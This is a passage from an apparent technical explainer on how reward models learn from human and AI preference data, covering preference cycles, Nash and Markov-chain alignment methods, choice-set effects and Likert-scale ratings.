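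Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. A model that keeps switching to the best reply to its own last strategy would go from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Munos and colleagues avoid this cycle by comparing the model's responses with responses from a blend of the current and original models. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this process converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

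Munos and colleagues tested their method on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. PaLM 2 preferred the best Nash model to a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time. A version that trained against its own current output lost narrowly to the RLHF model, and one that trained only against the original model won 15% of the time. They say they did not aim to show that one method is superior, since the two approaches relied on different learned models and they did not tune the settings heavily. The experiment also didn't test whether the method handles cycles well, because the best Nash model beat all 13 others and so there was no cycle at the top.

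### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The two-number version of the General Preference Model can represent a cycle but has trouble representing a response that is better than everything in it. The model treats each response as an arrow in a plane, and a response beats only those less than half a turn away in one direction. The arrows in a cycle of three are spread too far around the circle to fit within half a turn, so no response can beat all three. Four numbers per response are enough to represent this case. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that complicated cycles can exceed the capacity of any fixed-length vector.

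Its hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary reward to the vector score:

score(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score(A over B)

If each response's cyclic scores average to zero, there is only one way to divide a set of preferences into a reward part and a cyclic part. In an earlier example, A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 70% of the time, and A beat C 75% of the time. The rewards for A, B and C are then 0.65, 0 and −0.65. The difference in reward between A and B accounts for 0.65 of the 0.85 log-odds that A beats B, and the cyclic part adds the other 0.20. The cyclic part also adds 0.20 for B over C and for C over A. These preferences are transitive but still have a cyclic part, because it includes everything that differences between rewards can't explain. A large cyclic part in a fitted model therefore doesn't prove that anyone has circular preferences.

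The separation is also imperfect in practice. In one trained model, the vectors did not average to zero, and according to the paper, the cyclic part may have picked up some of the ranking.

The paper compares the three models on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which each question has several responses.

| Starting model | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
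| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

With Gemma 2B, the General Preference Model led by seven points on the first RewardBench, but that lead has shrunk to half a point. The hybrid leads by about one point, which is hard to credit to better handling of cycles because removing a single component changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. The paper highlights questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid did best. Scores on those questions move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies there are about 102 of them, and the hybrid got one more right than the best baseline with each starting model.

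The direct test of cycles again used artificial ones built from UltraFeedback scores, but added a fourth response that was better than the other three. The hybrid learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a four-number General Preference Model, while the two-number version failed to learn the cycle.

The hybrid did better as a guide for training chatbots. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where an AI judges the answers, a chatbot trained with it won 46.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. The hybrid got this result with a schedule that, in round t, multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the reward part always had more than one and a half times its normal weight.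 Because the best result came from a method that reduced the weight of the cyclic part, it is weak evidence that cycles matter.

### Moving from one response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, since it prepares a model for the worst possible opponent. They propose a process in which a response is repeatedly replaced by one that people tend to prefer. The chance of moving from x to y is proportional to

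(original model's probability of y) × e^(score of y over x)

The aligned model gives each response as often as the process visits it in the long run. If the scores are log-odds and the original model gives A, B and C equally often, then in the 70% cycle the process moves from A to C 62% of the time, stays at A 27% and moves to B 11%. The same pattern holds from B and C, so the aligned model again gives each response a third of the time.

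The methods give different results when the margins are unequal. The table uses the earlier case, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise a Bradley-Terry reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash strategy | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 24% | 34% |

The results differ partly because the Markov chain stays tied to the original model, while the methods in the first two rows omit the usual penalty. But the methods also differ in what they treat as a fair response to a cycle, and the votes don't determine which is right.

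Koriyama and Liang also prove that the choice of method matters less when preferences are nearly transitive. If differences between rewards explain the scores perfectly, the Markov chain and Nash learning with the usual penalty both give the same answer as RLHF. If they explain the scores almost perfectly, the first round of either method closely matches RLHF with a reward equal to each response's average score against the original model's output. The second round corrects for the cyclic part, and later rounds change little. Developers who expect only mild circularity could stop after two rounds.

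### Correcting the labels instead

*Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps the Bradley-Terry model and changes the data. The paper calls its single scale an approximation to preferences that are not fully transitive, but its filters treat many contradictions as errors. One filter uses a reward model trained only on labels that people have checked. It keeps a comparison from a public dataset if the label matches the choice of this model and of either a second reward model or a group of AI judges.

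The checked model gives each response one number, so its scores can't match all three comparisons in a cycle. The filter therefore always rejects at least one of them, whether it was a mistake or a considered judgement. An experimental version of the final model also trained on the rejected comparisons with their labels reversed, so "C beats A" became "A beats C".

Skywork's main 8B model averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the paper's comparison, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. Adding the reversed comparisons raised the 8B model's average to 88.6%. On RewardBench 2, the main model scored 84.1%, and the hybrid model, which started from the same Llama 3.1 8B, scored 71.0%. The Skywork model had 26 million training pairs and the hybrid had 80,000, so these scores are not a fair comparison of the two methods. They do suggest that more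 and cleaner data currently help much more than a cyclic component.

However, these benchmarks favour filtering because most of their questions have a clearly better response. They give a model no credit for preserving reasonable disagreement. The paper estimates that about three quarters of its comparisons are objective and says cycles cluster in the rest. It also acknowledges that its annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences.

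### What a cycle might mean

People who treat a cycle as a mistake often rely on the money pump, an argument that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. They pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They now have A again but are three pence poorer, and the same trades can be repeated.

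Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a person who sees what is happening can refuse the next trade, because the value of a swap may depend on the swaps before it. Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a persistent trader can design a sequence of offers that exploits even someone who plans ahead. Other critics accept that acting on circular preferences can leave a person worse off but deny that this makes the preferences mistaken. The argument has less force for annotators, who never trade one response for another. The nearest equivalent is a training process that moves from A to C to B and back to A, using computing time without improving the model. Nash learning avoids that loop even though the preferences remain circular.

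A cycle might also arise because the comparisons used different criteria, as in the artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback. Deleting a comparison would then discard a legitimate concern. Mixing the responses would also be a poor remedy, because a user who wants accuracy should get the accurate response every time, rather than a third of the time. It would be better to record which criterion the evaluator used, or to ask the user which one matters. The General Preference Model and the hybrid can represent the conflict, but their training does not identify the criteria behind it.

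If people would stand by all three preferences after seeing that they form a cycle, there is a case for respecting them. In the 70% cycle, whichever response the chatbot settles on, another is chosen over it 70% of the time. Nash learning and the Markov chain both leave the cycle in place and randomise among the responses. The risk is that they do the same when the cycle comes from an error. Random slips mostly create cycles among responses of similar quality, where randomising does little harm. A shared factual mistake is more serious, because the chatbot could then keep giving a response with the wrong dose of ibuprofen some of the time.

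Developers could find out which explanation applies by showing evaluators their own cycles and asking them to revise or explain their choices. An evaluator who changes an answer had made a mistake, while one who gives a different reason for each choice was using several criteria. Developers can't do this with the artificial cycles in these experiments, because no evaluator produced them.

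## Choosing the best of several responses

An evaluator who picks the best of four responses reads twice as many as one who compares two, and provides three comparisons instead of one. If the evaluator picks A from A, B, C and D, we learn that they prefer A to each of the others. We don't learn how they would rank B, C and D, so three of the six pairs remain unknown.

Two other formats collect more information from an evaluator who reads the same four responses. In best-worst choice, the evaluator names the best response and the worst, which leaves only the order of the middle two unknown. In a full ranking, the evaluator puts all four in order.

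| Question about four responses | Possible answers | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 choice | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Best-worst choice | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 6 of 6 |

With nine responses, the three formats settle 8, 15 and 36 of the 36 pairs.

Asking for a full ranking also makes cycles impossible, so the question itself imposes transitivity before any formula is applied. Comparing four responses in pairs takes six comparisons, which can be answered in 64 ways, and only 24 of those match a ranking. Someone with circular preferences could reveal them in pairwise comparisons but would have to contradict at least one of those preferences to produce a ranking.

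### Luce's rule

The Bradley-Terry formula gives an option its share of the total strength of two options. Luce's choice rule does the same for any number:

P(A chosen from A, B and C) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + s(C))

As before, reward models use e^r as the strength. The loss for a choice of A is then

loss = ln(e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) − r(A)

The Plackett-Luce formula, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, extends the rule to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the evaluator picks the best response, sets it aside, and picks the best of the rest:

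P(A first, B second, C third) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + s(C)) × s(B) / (s(B) + s(C))

If A and B have strengths of 7 and 3, evaluators choose A 2.33 times as often as B. Adding C with a strength of 5 changes the shares to 47% for A, 20% for B and 33% for C, but the ratio of A to B stays the same. Each share is a response's strength divided by the total, so the total cancels when one share is divided by another. This property is Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies to choice probabilities, unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, which applies to collective rankings. Plackett-Luce has the same property, so A has a 70% chance of ranking above B whatever else is on the list.

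The Plackett-Luce formula also assumes that people rank from the top down. Suppose three responses have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Someone who picks the best first will put the strongest response last about 10% of the time. Someone who starts by eliminating the worst, with chances inversely proportional to strength, will put it last 14% of the time. In best-worst choice, people make both kinds of judgement, so a developer has to decide how to combine them.

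### Adding a paraphrase

Suppose half the evaluators prefer the accurate answer A from the running example, and half prefer the warm answer C. The developers then add A′, which makes the same points as A in different words.

| | A | A′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| People who see A and A′ as one option | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose people are evenly split between responses A and C, and we add A′, a paraphrase of A that is just as good. Luce's rule keeps the odds between A and C even, so it predicts that each of the three responses gets a third of the choices. But the paraphrase gives people who prefer C no reason to switch, so C should keep its half while people who prefer A divide their choices between the two versions.

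C won twice as often as A, so a reward model trained on these three-way choices gives C a reward 0.69 higher. This difference predicts that C would beat A 67% of the time in a pairwise comparison, but they would actually tie. Adding the paraphrase has lowered A's reward even though nobody has changed their mind about A.

### When the less popular answer gets the higher reward

Xu, Dong and colleagues showed in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) that a reward model trained on choices among several responses can reverse a majority preference. In their example, 60% of people prefer one type of response, 40% prefer another, and nobody distinguishes between responses of the type they prefer. If each question shows two responses of the popular type and one of the other, the choices split 30%, 30% and 40%. The reward model then scores the less popular type 0.29 higher. With pairwise comparisons, it would score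 the popular type 0.41 higher.

Their general result is that, among questions that show both types, a type gets the higher reward only if people choose it more often than its share of the responses shown. In a pairwise comparison that share is always half, so any majority is enough. In larger sets the share depends on what the language model tends to write. For a type that makes up 80% of the model's output, the thresholds are as follows.

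| Responses per question | Share of people who must prefer the type |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 60% |
| 4 | More than 66% |
| 9 | More than 77% |

As a language model gets better at writing what most people want, it becomes harder for that kind of response to receive the higher reward.

Xu and colleagues then tested this on a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. Another copy of GPT-4 replaced the human annotators, instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it was shown one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on the pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. One trained on the sets of four was right less than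 half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

The experiment confirms the mechanism but shows little about how often it causes problems. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of each set of four and won 70% of the time, just short of the threshold. They would have passed it in sets of two GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. Real responses also rarely fall into two types whose members are interchangeable.

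Even with pairwise data, some training methods can produce a model that favors the less popular idea. Xu and colleagues also examined inclusive learning, which uses the language model's own probability for a response as the measure of that response's strength. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short idea that can be phrased in 10 ways, and 40% prefer a longer one that can be phrased in 100. To match the pairwise data, the model must make each phrasing of the short idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the long one. The short idea's 10 phrasings together then have odds of 15 to 100, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

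### Splitting answers into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust. Whether it helps depends on what the evaluator was asked. Their example with two popular responses, A and A′, and one less popular response, C, gives these results:

| Data and method | Predicted share who prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Best-of-3 choice, Luce's rule | 43% |
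| Best-of-3 choice, split into pairs | 43% |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 67% |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 60% |

The true share is 60%. Splitting a best-of-3 choice into pairs doesn't help because it can't restore missing preferences. When C wins, the pairs show C beating both A and A′. When A wins, they show A beating both C and A′, but not that the same person also prefers A′ to C. A full ranking includes that preference. Fitting Plackett-Luce to full rankings gets the order right but exaggerates the majority, while splitting the rankings into pairs recovers the exact share.

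OpenAI split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because the same response could appear in up to eight pairs. OpenAI therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses:

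loss = (1 / number of pairs) × the sum over pairs of ln(1 + e^(r(lower) − r(higher)))

Because the method averages over the pairs in each ranking, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, even though it contains six times as many pairs. The method also takes less computation, because the reward model processes each response once instead of once for every pair it appears in.

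Splitting a ranking into pairs assumes that the evaluator would have given the same answers if each pair had appeared alone. It also treats the pairs as independent evidence, even though one mistake can affect several of them. If an evaluator misreads the best of nine responses and puts it last, all eight pairs that include it are reversed. Averaging over the pairs limits the weight of the whole ranking but does not correct the mistake.

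### What pairs cannot reveal

In the duplicate example, best-of-3 choices can show that A and A′ are alike even when A, A′ and C all tie in pairwise comparisons. The best-of-3 shares are 25% for A, 25% for A′ and 50% for C, instead of a third each. Luce's rule gives misleading results with these shares, but a better formula could use the information they contain.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. In its model, each option's value follows a bell curve across people, and the values can be correlated, so that someone who likes A more than average probably likes A′ more than average too. With three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise results equally well, whereas best-of-3 choices identify the pattern uniquely. But the number of answers needed grows roughly with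 the square of the number of options.

Correlations could help a chatbot adapt to individual users. The researchers tested this, though not on chatbot responses, by showing a model how a person had ranked four options and asking it to predict that person's choice between two others. On one set of artificial data with strong correlations, the model trained on best-of-3 choices was right 79% of the time, while Luce's rule and a correlated model trained on pairs did no better than guessing. The gains were much smaller on real data. On complete sushi rankings, accuracy was 68% for best-of-3, 66% for Luce's rule and 65% for pairs. On joke and film ratings, best-of-3 did about as well as Luce's rule.

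Near-copies of a response can also distort rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons, as the link with Borda count implies. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF with two options almost always produced the majority's favourite, but adding a third option made it switch to the other of the original two.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose weighting each response to fix the problem with near-copies. They represent responses as points in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. In one of their examples, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added, the third response and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other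 two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights, adding a close enough copy hardly changes any reward.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the method with descriptions of Paris, which GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged. The simulated annotators cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but those focused on art came first after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers caution that the case study doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. The weights also depend on how well the chosen representation captures what people care about. For example, two replies that differ only in the dose of ibuprofen might look like copies.

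### Decoys and middle options

Psychologists have found other ways the available options can affect a choice. In 1972 Tversky described the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. The paraphrase is an extreme case. Tversky proposed that people eliminate options by considering one quality at a time. Someone who starts with warmth drops A and A′ together, while someone who starts with accuracy drops C and then must choose between the two versions of A.

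The attraction effect works in the opposite direction. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in 1982. As *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes their design, one group chose between two comparable products, and another group chose from the same two plus a decoy. The decoy was worse than one product, the target, in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. Hardly anyone should want the decoy, yet adding it made people more likely to choose the target.

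In the running example, a decoy for A could have an accuracy of 7 and a warmth of 1. It is worse than A on both, but more accurate than C. Suppose that A and C tie when shown without the decoy, and that when it is added, 60% of people choose A, 40% choose C, and nobody chooses the decoy. The decoy would then cause the reward model to score A 0.41 higher than C.

The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, favours an option that lies between two extremes. B has this advantage when it appears with A and C. If the developers replaced C with an even colder and more accurate answer than A, A would have the advantage instead. A reward model scores each response separately, so it would include a response's average advantage in its score, whatever the alternatives. A language model's typical answers probably fall between its unusual ones more often than the reverse, so this effect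 would tend to reward typical answers.

These effects make it hard to predict how a near-copy will change people's choices. An equally good copy of A should take choices from A, while a slightly worse copy might increase A's share. Sampling four responses from one language model can easily produce both kinds of copy. The two effects also require different formulas. A model with correlated values can explain the similarity effect, because there a new option only takes choices away. It can't explain the attraction effect, in which A's share goes up, because if each person picks the option with the highest value, adding an option can never make another one more popular.

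It is unclear how much the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites two 2014 papers that reported failures to replicate it, one by Shane Frederick and colleagues and one by Yang and Lynn. Frederick and colleagues found the effect when numbers described every quality of a product, but usually not when people could taste the product or see a picture of it. Huber and colleagues replied the same year that the effect is reliable when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Both sides could be right. If so, the effect is probably weak for chatbot responses, because annotators read prose rather than a table of scores and may not notice that one response is worse than another in every respect.

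### Tests on people and AI judges

Butler and Pogrebna collected the most useful human data here, although their 100 students chose between lotteries rather than responses. The students compared the lotteries in pairs and also ranked all three in each set. When a student answered the same pairwise question twice, the answers agreed 68.1% of the time, so some inconsistency is noise. But when students chose the riskiest lottery over a guaranteed payment in a pairwise comparison, they ranked the two in the same order only 47.2% of the time.

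The change was largest in the set that produced the most cycles. In 129 of 200 comparisons, students preferred a lottery that paid £27, £5 or £5 to a guaranteed £10. In 97 of those 129 cases, the student ranked the guaranteed £10 above that lottery when a third lottery was also shown. Butler and Pogrebna say that the attraction, compromise and similarity effects cannot explain this reversal. These figures show that pairwise preferences taken from a ranking can differ a great deal from the answers people give when they compare two options directly. Like the cycle rates from the same experiment, though, they are not estimates for ordinary questions.

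There seems to be no comparable test of human annotators who judge chatbot responses. Developers could easily run one by showing some annotators only two responses and showing others the same two with various third responses.

Valkanova and Yordanov ran such tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking them to hire one of two candidates. In one example, a nurse with three years' experience of clinical decisions and six of patient care competed with a nurse who had six and three. The decoy had two years of clinical decisions and five of patient care. Adding a decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the first candidate in all six occupations, and GPT-4 in five. The effect remained when the prompt warned about decoys. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect. The candidates' qualities were mostly given as numbers, and the attraction effect in people is strongest with numbers. Both models are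 also now old.

Evidence from 2026 points more towards the similarity effect. Arena's votes cannot reveal this effect because it shows only two answers at a time, so *Similar Models, Broken Odds* gave AI judges three. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two raised the log-odds of the uncopied answer over the copied one by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the judge. If a judge had treated the two copies as a single option, the rise would have been 0.69. The judges were much closer to Luce's rule than to the people in the duplicate example, though the near-copies were not exact paraphrases.

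*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks a label for a customer's question. On a set of banking questions, adding an unrelated or loosely similar label changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of an existing label changed it in 15%. When the choice was already close, these rates rose to 14% to 16% for unrelated or loosely similar labels and 31% for paraphrases. Part of this is noise, since Jev's probabilities also shifted when the researchers repeated the same question. A label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, as the similarity effect predicts.

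The test closest to preference training is in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which used responses from UltraFeedback. A Llama 3 judge ranked responses A, B and C, then ranked A, B and D. Swapping the third response reversed the order of A and B in these shares of cases:

| Judge | Third response shown last | Third response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

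The larger judge was more stable, but the position of the swapped response mattered more than the judge's size. Some of these reversals may come from near ties, where any small change to the prompt would have flipped the choice.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models choose less accurately as the number of candidates grows. To check whether longer prompts caused this, the researchers kept the candidates the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On a question-answering task, the added text changed Qwen3 30B's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On a medical task, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.5 points on average, but the researchers conclude that length alone can't explain the decline seen with more candidates. An AI judge that picks the best of nine responses may therefore produce more pairwise comparisons than one that chooses between two, but get more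 of them wrong.

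## Ratings on a scale

An evaluator can give a response a Likert rating without comparing it to another response, and a low rating shows that the response is bad even if every alternative is worse. However, developers have to decide what the numbers mean.

### Regression and cut-points

The simplest method treats the rating itself as the reward. The reward model learns to predict it by regression, with a loss equal to the squared error:

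loss = (predicted reward − rating)²

If three people rate a response 1, 4 and 5, the prediction with the lowest total loss is the mean, 3.33. Averaging ratings makes sense only if the steps between categories are equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as moving from 4 to 5, and if every rater uses the scale in the same way. A 4 also has to mean the same thing for a reply about ibuprofen as for a poem, because the model learns one scale for all prompts.

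An ordinal model drops the assumption of equal steps. It supposes that a rater perceives a response's quality with some random error, then picks a category according to where that impression falls among a set of cut-points. A five-point scale has four cut-points. If the errors follow a logistic curve,

P(rating is k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − c(k)))

where r is the reward and c(k) is the cut-point between category k and the next one up. With cut-points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, two responses would get these ratings:

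| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 15% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 38% | 23% | 27% |

Category 3 covers twice as much of the reward scale here as category 2 or 4. Training adjusts the cut-points and the rewards together to make the observed ratings as probable as possible, so developers don't have to decide in advance how far "good" is from "very good". But the size of each step is relative to the size of the random errors. As with Bradley-Terry, how often people give an answer determines how large a difference it represents.

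### When the labels pick the winner

Suppose three evaluators each give response X a 3, while response Y gets a 1, a 4 and a 5. Y has the higher mean, 3.33 against 3. Relabeling the top two categories from 4 and 5 to 3.3 and 3.6 keeps all the categories in order and changes no evaluator's choice, but it lowers Y's mean to 2.63, so X now has the higher mean.

The new labels would suit a scale on which the top categories are only slightly better than "acceptable" and a 1 is far worse. Such a scale may fit medical advice, where a dangerous reply is further below an acceptable one than an excellent reply is above it. A developer who uses the numbers 1 to 5 decides, probably without meaning to, how many pleased raters make up for one appalled rater.

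Relabelling can't reverse every result. If the share of ratings at or above each category is at least as large for one response as for another, the first response's mean will be at least as high with any labels that keep the categories in order. X and Y don't meet this condition. All of X's ratings are 2 or higher, compared with two thirds of Y's, but only Y has ratings of 4 or higher.

An ordinal model can also favour either response, depending on its cut-points. With the cut-points above, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for X and about 1 for Y. With cut-points at −3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which make category 4 narrow and put category 1 far below the rest, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for X and −0.24 for Y. The ordinal model has the advantage of estimating the cut-points from all the ratings. But the cut-points still describe how people use the categories, which may differ from how much harm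 a reply rated 1 would do.

### Errors from averaging

Psychologists have long averaged ratings in the same way. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of slides on these methods, gives the total as 68.

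Liddell and Kruschke showed that this practice can produce a difference between two groups where none exists, hide a real difference, or reverse the groups' order. Averaging several ratings did not solve the problem. Kruschke's blog, Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018), gives an example with star ratings of two films. A standard comparison of means strongly favoured one film, while a cut-point model with bell-curve errors strongly favoured the other and fitted the ratings much better.

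An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose cut-points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 divide people's impressions into ratings from 1 to 5. Impressions of one response average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so nearly everyone rates it 4 or 5. Impressions of another average 5 with a standard deviation of 3, because some people love it and others hate it. The second response has the higher average impression, but its mean rating is only 3.9, compared with 4.5 for the first. The scale stops at 5, so enthusiasts can't raise the average as much as critics lower it.

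The formula in the previous section would not fix this, because it gives every response the same spread. The model would have to estimate a separate spread for each response, which is feasible for a film with thousands of ratings but not for a chatbot reply with three. Some researchers, including Geoff Norman in 2010, have defended treating ratings as numbers. The two approaches usually agree when the responses have similar spreads and few ratings are at the ends of the scale, so the risk of error is greatest for responses that divide people.

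### Strict raters and lenient raters

Ordinal models often still assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. When Kruschke fitted ratings of 30 films in Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2017), he used the same cut-points for every film, on the grounds that everyone sees the same response scale. He called this a typical assumption.

Survey research gives reasons to doubt that a rating means the same thing from every respondent. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) describes Anne-Wil Harzing's comparison of response styles in 26 countries. Japanese respondents agreed with statements the least, disagreed the most and chose the midpoint most often. Styles also differed within countries, for example between Malay and Chinese respondents in Malaysia. A later study found that respondents chose midpoints and extremes less often on a seven-point scale than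 on a five-point scale, but the differences between countries remained.

Individuals also differ in how they answer. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that extreme answers are most common among people who see themselves as self-reliant. On Likert scales, the tendency to agree was strongest among people who saw themselves as similar to others. When questions asked people to compare themselves with a described person, the tendency to agree was strongest among those who saw themselves as self-reliant but connected to others. A correction for someone's response style on one type of question may therefore fail on another.

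These studies mostly concern statements about oneself, so they don't show how much annotators' styles differ when they rate chatbot replies. For those ratings, a habit of agreeing may matter little, but strictness and a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale could matter more. If a strict rater gives a good reply 3 and a lenient rater gives a mediocre one 4, regression trains the model to score the mediocre reply higher. In a pairwise comparison, one person judges both replies, so strictness cancels out.

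Psychometricians can estimate strictness with a many-facet Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to human ratings of summaries and another to AI ratings. For any two neighbouring categories,

log-odds of the higher category = quality − rater's severity − severity of the criterion − size of the step

If a rater with severity 0 is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4, a rater with severity 1 who gives it one of those scores will choose 3 about 73% of the time. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of model to survey ratings of online comments.

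The method needs raters to score some of the same responses. If one person rates only the first batch and another rates only the second, low scores in the first batch could come from a strict rater or from poor responses. The formula also treats a rater's style as a shift up or down, so someone who uses only 1 and 5 would need a separate set of cut-points.

### How AI judges use the scale

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 AI models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. The judges also tended to give high scores. On a ten-point scale, some gave an average score between 7 and 8 to responses that had lost a comparison.

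High scores leave little room to distinguish good responses. In pairs where GPT-4 had picked a winner, Llama 3 70B rated the responses as follows.

| Scale | Winner rated higher | Same rating | Winner rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale separated more pairs, though it put some of them in the wrong order. Girrbach and colleagues suggest averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. A judge that gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5 would produce a rating of 4.4. This removes most ties and the randomness between runs, and it raised average accuracy on pairwise tests by up to five percentage points. But a weighted average again assumes that the steps between scores are equal.

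Different judges also use the same scale differently. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) asked several language models to score from −10 to 10 how strongly a text supported or opposed a value such as benevolence. For a typical text, the variance between models was 12.6. When the researchers instead had the models rank texts and derived scores from the rankings, the variance fell to 2.1. The derived scores also matched human labels better, putting 84.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 77.4% for the direct scores. Part of the fall in variance may come from rescaling the derived scores to a common range. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the models agreed more about order than about amounts.

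### What a score adds

Ratings still have an advantage over comparisons, because they let developers set a fixed threshold for quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that a regression model trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful) usually gives scores in that range. A developer can then discard every training example that scores below 3. A fixed threshold doesn't work for Bradley-Terry rewards, which are learned from comparisons and have no natural zero. On one benchmark, the Bradley-Terry rewards from the paper's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

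Ratings could also help with aggregation, because they might show how much people care. In the earlier example of a chatbot that advises college applicants, students who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant could rate a reply that mentions it 5 and a reply that omits it 1. Wealthier students could rate the same replies 3 and 4. A method that adds up ratings could then favour the reply that does more good, even if most users prefer the other one.

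Adding up ratings works only if one person's points can be compared with another's. Suppose one rater gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 3, while a second gives A a 2 and B a 3. A wins by 7 points to 6. But if the second rater seldom leaves the middle of the scale, their one-point preference for B may be as strong as a three-point preference from the first rater. In that case B should win, because the first rater prefers A by only two points.

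In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when people report how strong their preferences are, as long as one person's scale can't be compared with another's. Avoiding the result requires comparing ratings between people, and what can be compared determines which rules for combining the ratings make sense.

| What can be compared between people | A rule this makes possible |
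|---|---|
| Sizes of gains and losses | Choose the response with the highest total benefit |
| Levels of benefit | Choose the response that is best for whoever benefits least |

If everyone rates every response, adding up benefits does not require comparable levels. A strict rater who takes a point off both A and B doesn't change which has the higher total. In most datasets, though, different people rate different responses, so a strict rater lowers the scores of only the responses they rate.

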